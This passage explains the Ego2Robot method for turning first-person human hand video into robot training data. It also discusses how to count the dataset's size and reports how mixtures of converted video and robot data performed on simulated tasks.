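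Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ego2Robot*, built a system that turns video of human hands into robot training data. They started with about 1,940 hours filmed from the wearer's point of view. In each frame, software finds the positions of the thumb, the fingers and the wrist and converts them into the position, angle and opening of a two-fingered gripper:

opening = distance from thumb tip to (0.7 × index fingertip + 0.3 × middle fingertip)

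The system then erases the human arm from the picture and fills in the background. It searches for a place where a robot could stand and reach the same points as the hand, and draws the robot's arm into the scene. It repeats this for 15 types of robot arm. Filters remove impossible movements, sudden jumps and scenes in which the robot no longer appears to be doing the original task. Because people move faster than remote-controlled robots, the researchers slowed the recordings by a factor of 1.7 to 4 during training.

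The result was 18,561 hours of robot data. Fifteen complete versions of 1,940 hours would have totaled about 29,100, so roughly a third is missing from the final dataset. The 18,561 hours also include the same human movements many times with different arms drawn in. Epoch AI doesn't count altered copies of images, and under the same rule this dataset would have at most 1,940 hours. Counting timesteps would be no clearer, because the total depends on how often the system records the robot's position. At 10 times a second, 18,561 hours contain 668 million timesteps, and at 30 times a second, 2 billion.

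Wang and colleagues tested the data by training one model on about 6,565 hours of existing robot data and others on mixtures of the two. They then gave all the models the same further training on 50 simulated tasks.

| Training data | Success on standard tasks | Success with random changes to the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 62.2% | 50.9% |
| 1 part converted video, 3 parts robot data | 61.4% | 51.0% |
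| Equal parts | 68.1% | 53.5% |
| 3 parts converted video, 1 part robot data | 64.1% | 49.2% |

The improvement must have come from what the videos showed, such as a greater variety of objects, rooms and arms, because every model processed the same number of frames, 19.2 million. The models used only a small part of the available data. Even at 10 frames a second, the robot data alone would contain about 236 million frames, and each model processed less than a tenth of that number.

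The mixture with the most converted video did worse than robot data alone when the scene changed. A study in Pei's survey found a similar limit, getting worse results with five times as much human data as robot data than with twice as much. Human video can supplement a small robot dataset, but neither experiment is evidence that it can replace one.

Preparing the video is also a large job. Lorica reports that the company with a million hours had to raise its processing speed from 14,000 to 440,000 hours of recordings a week. The increase cut the time needed to process a million hours from well over a year to a little more than two weeks.
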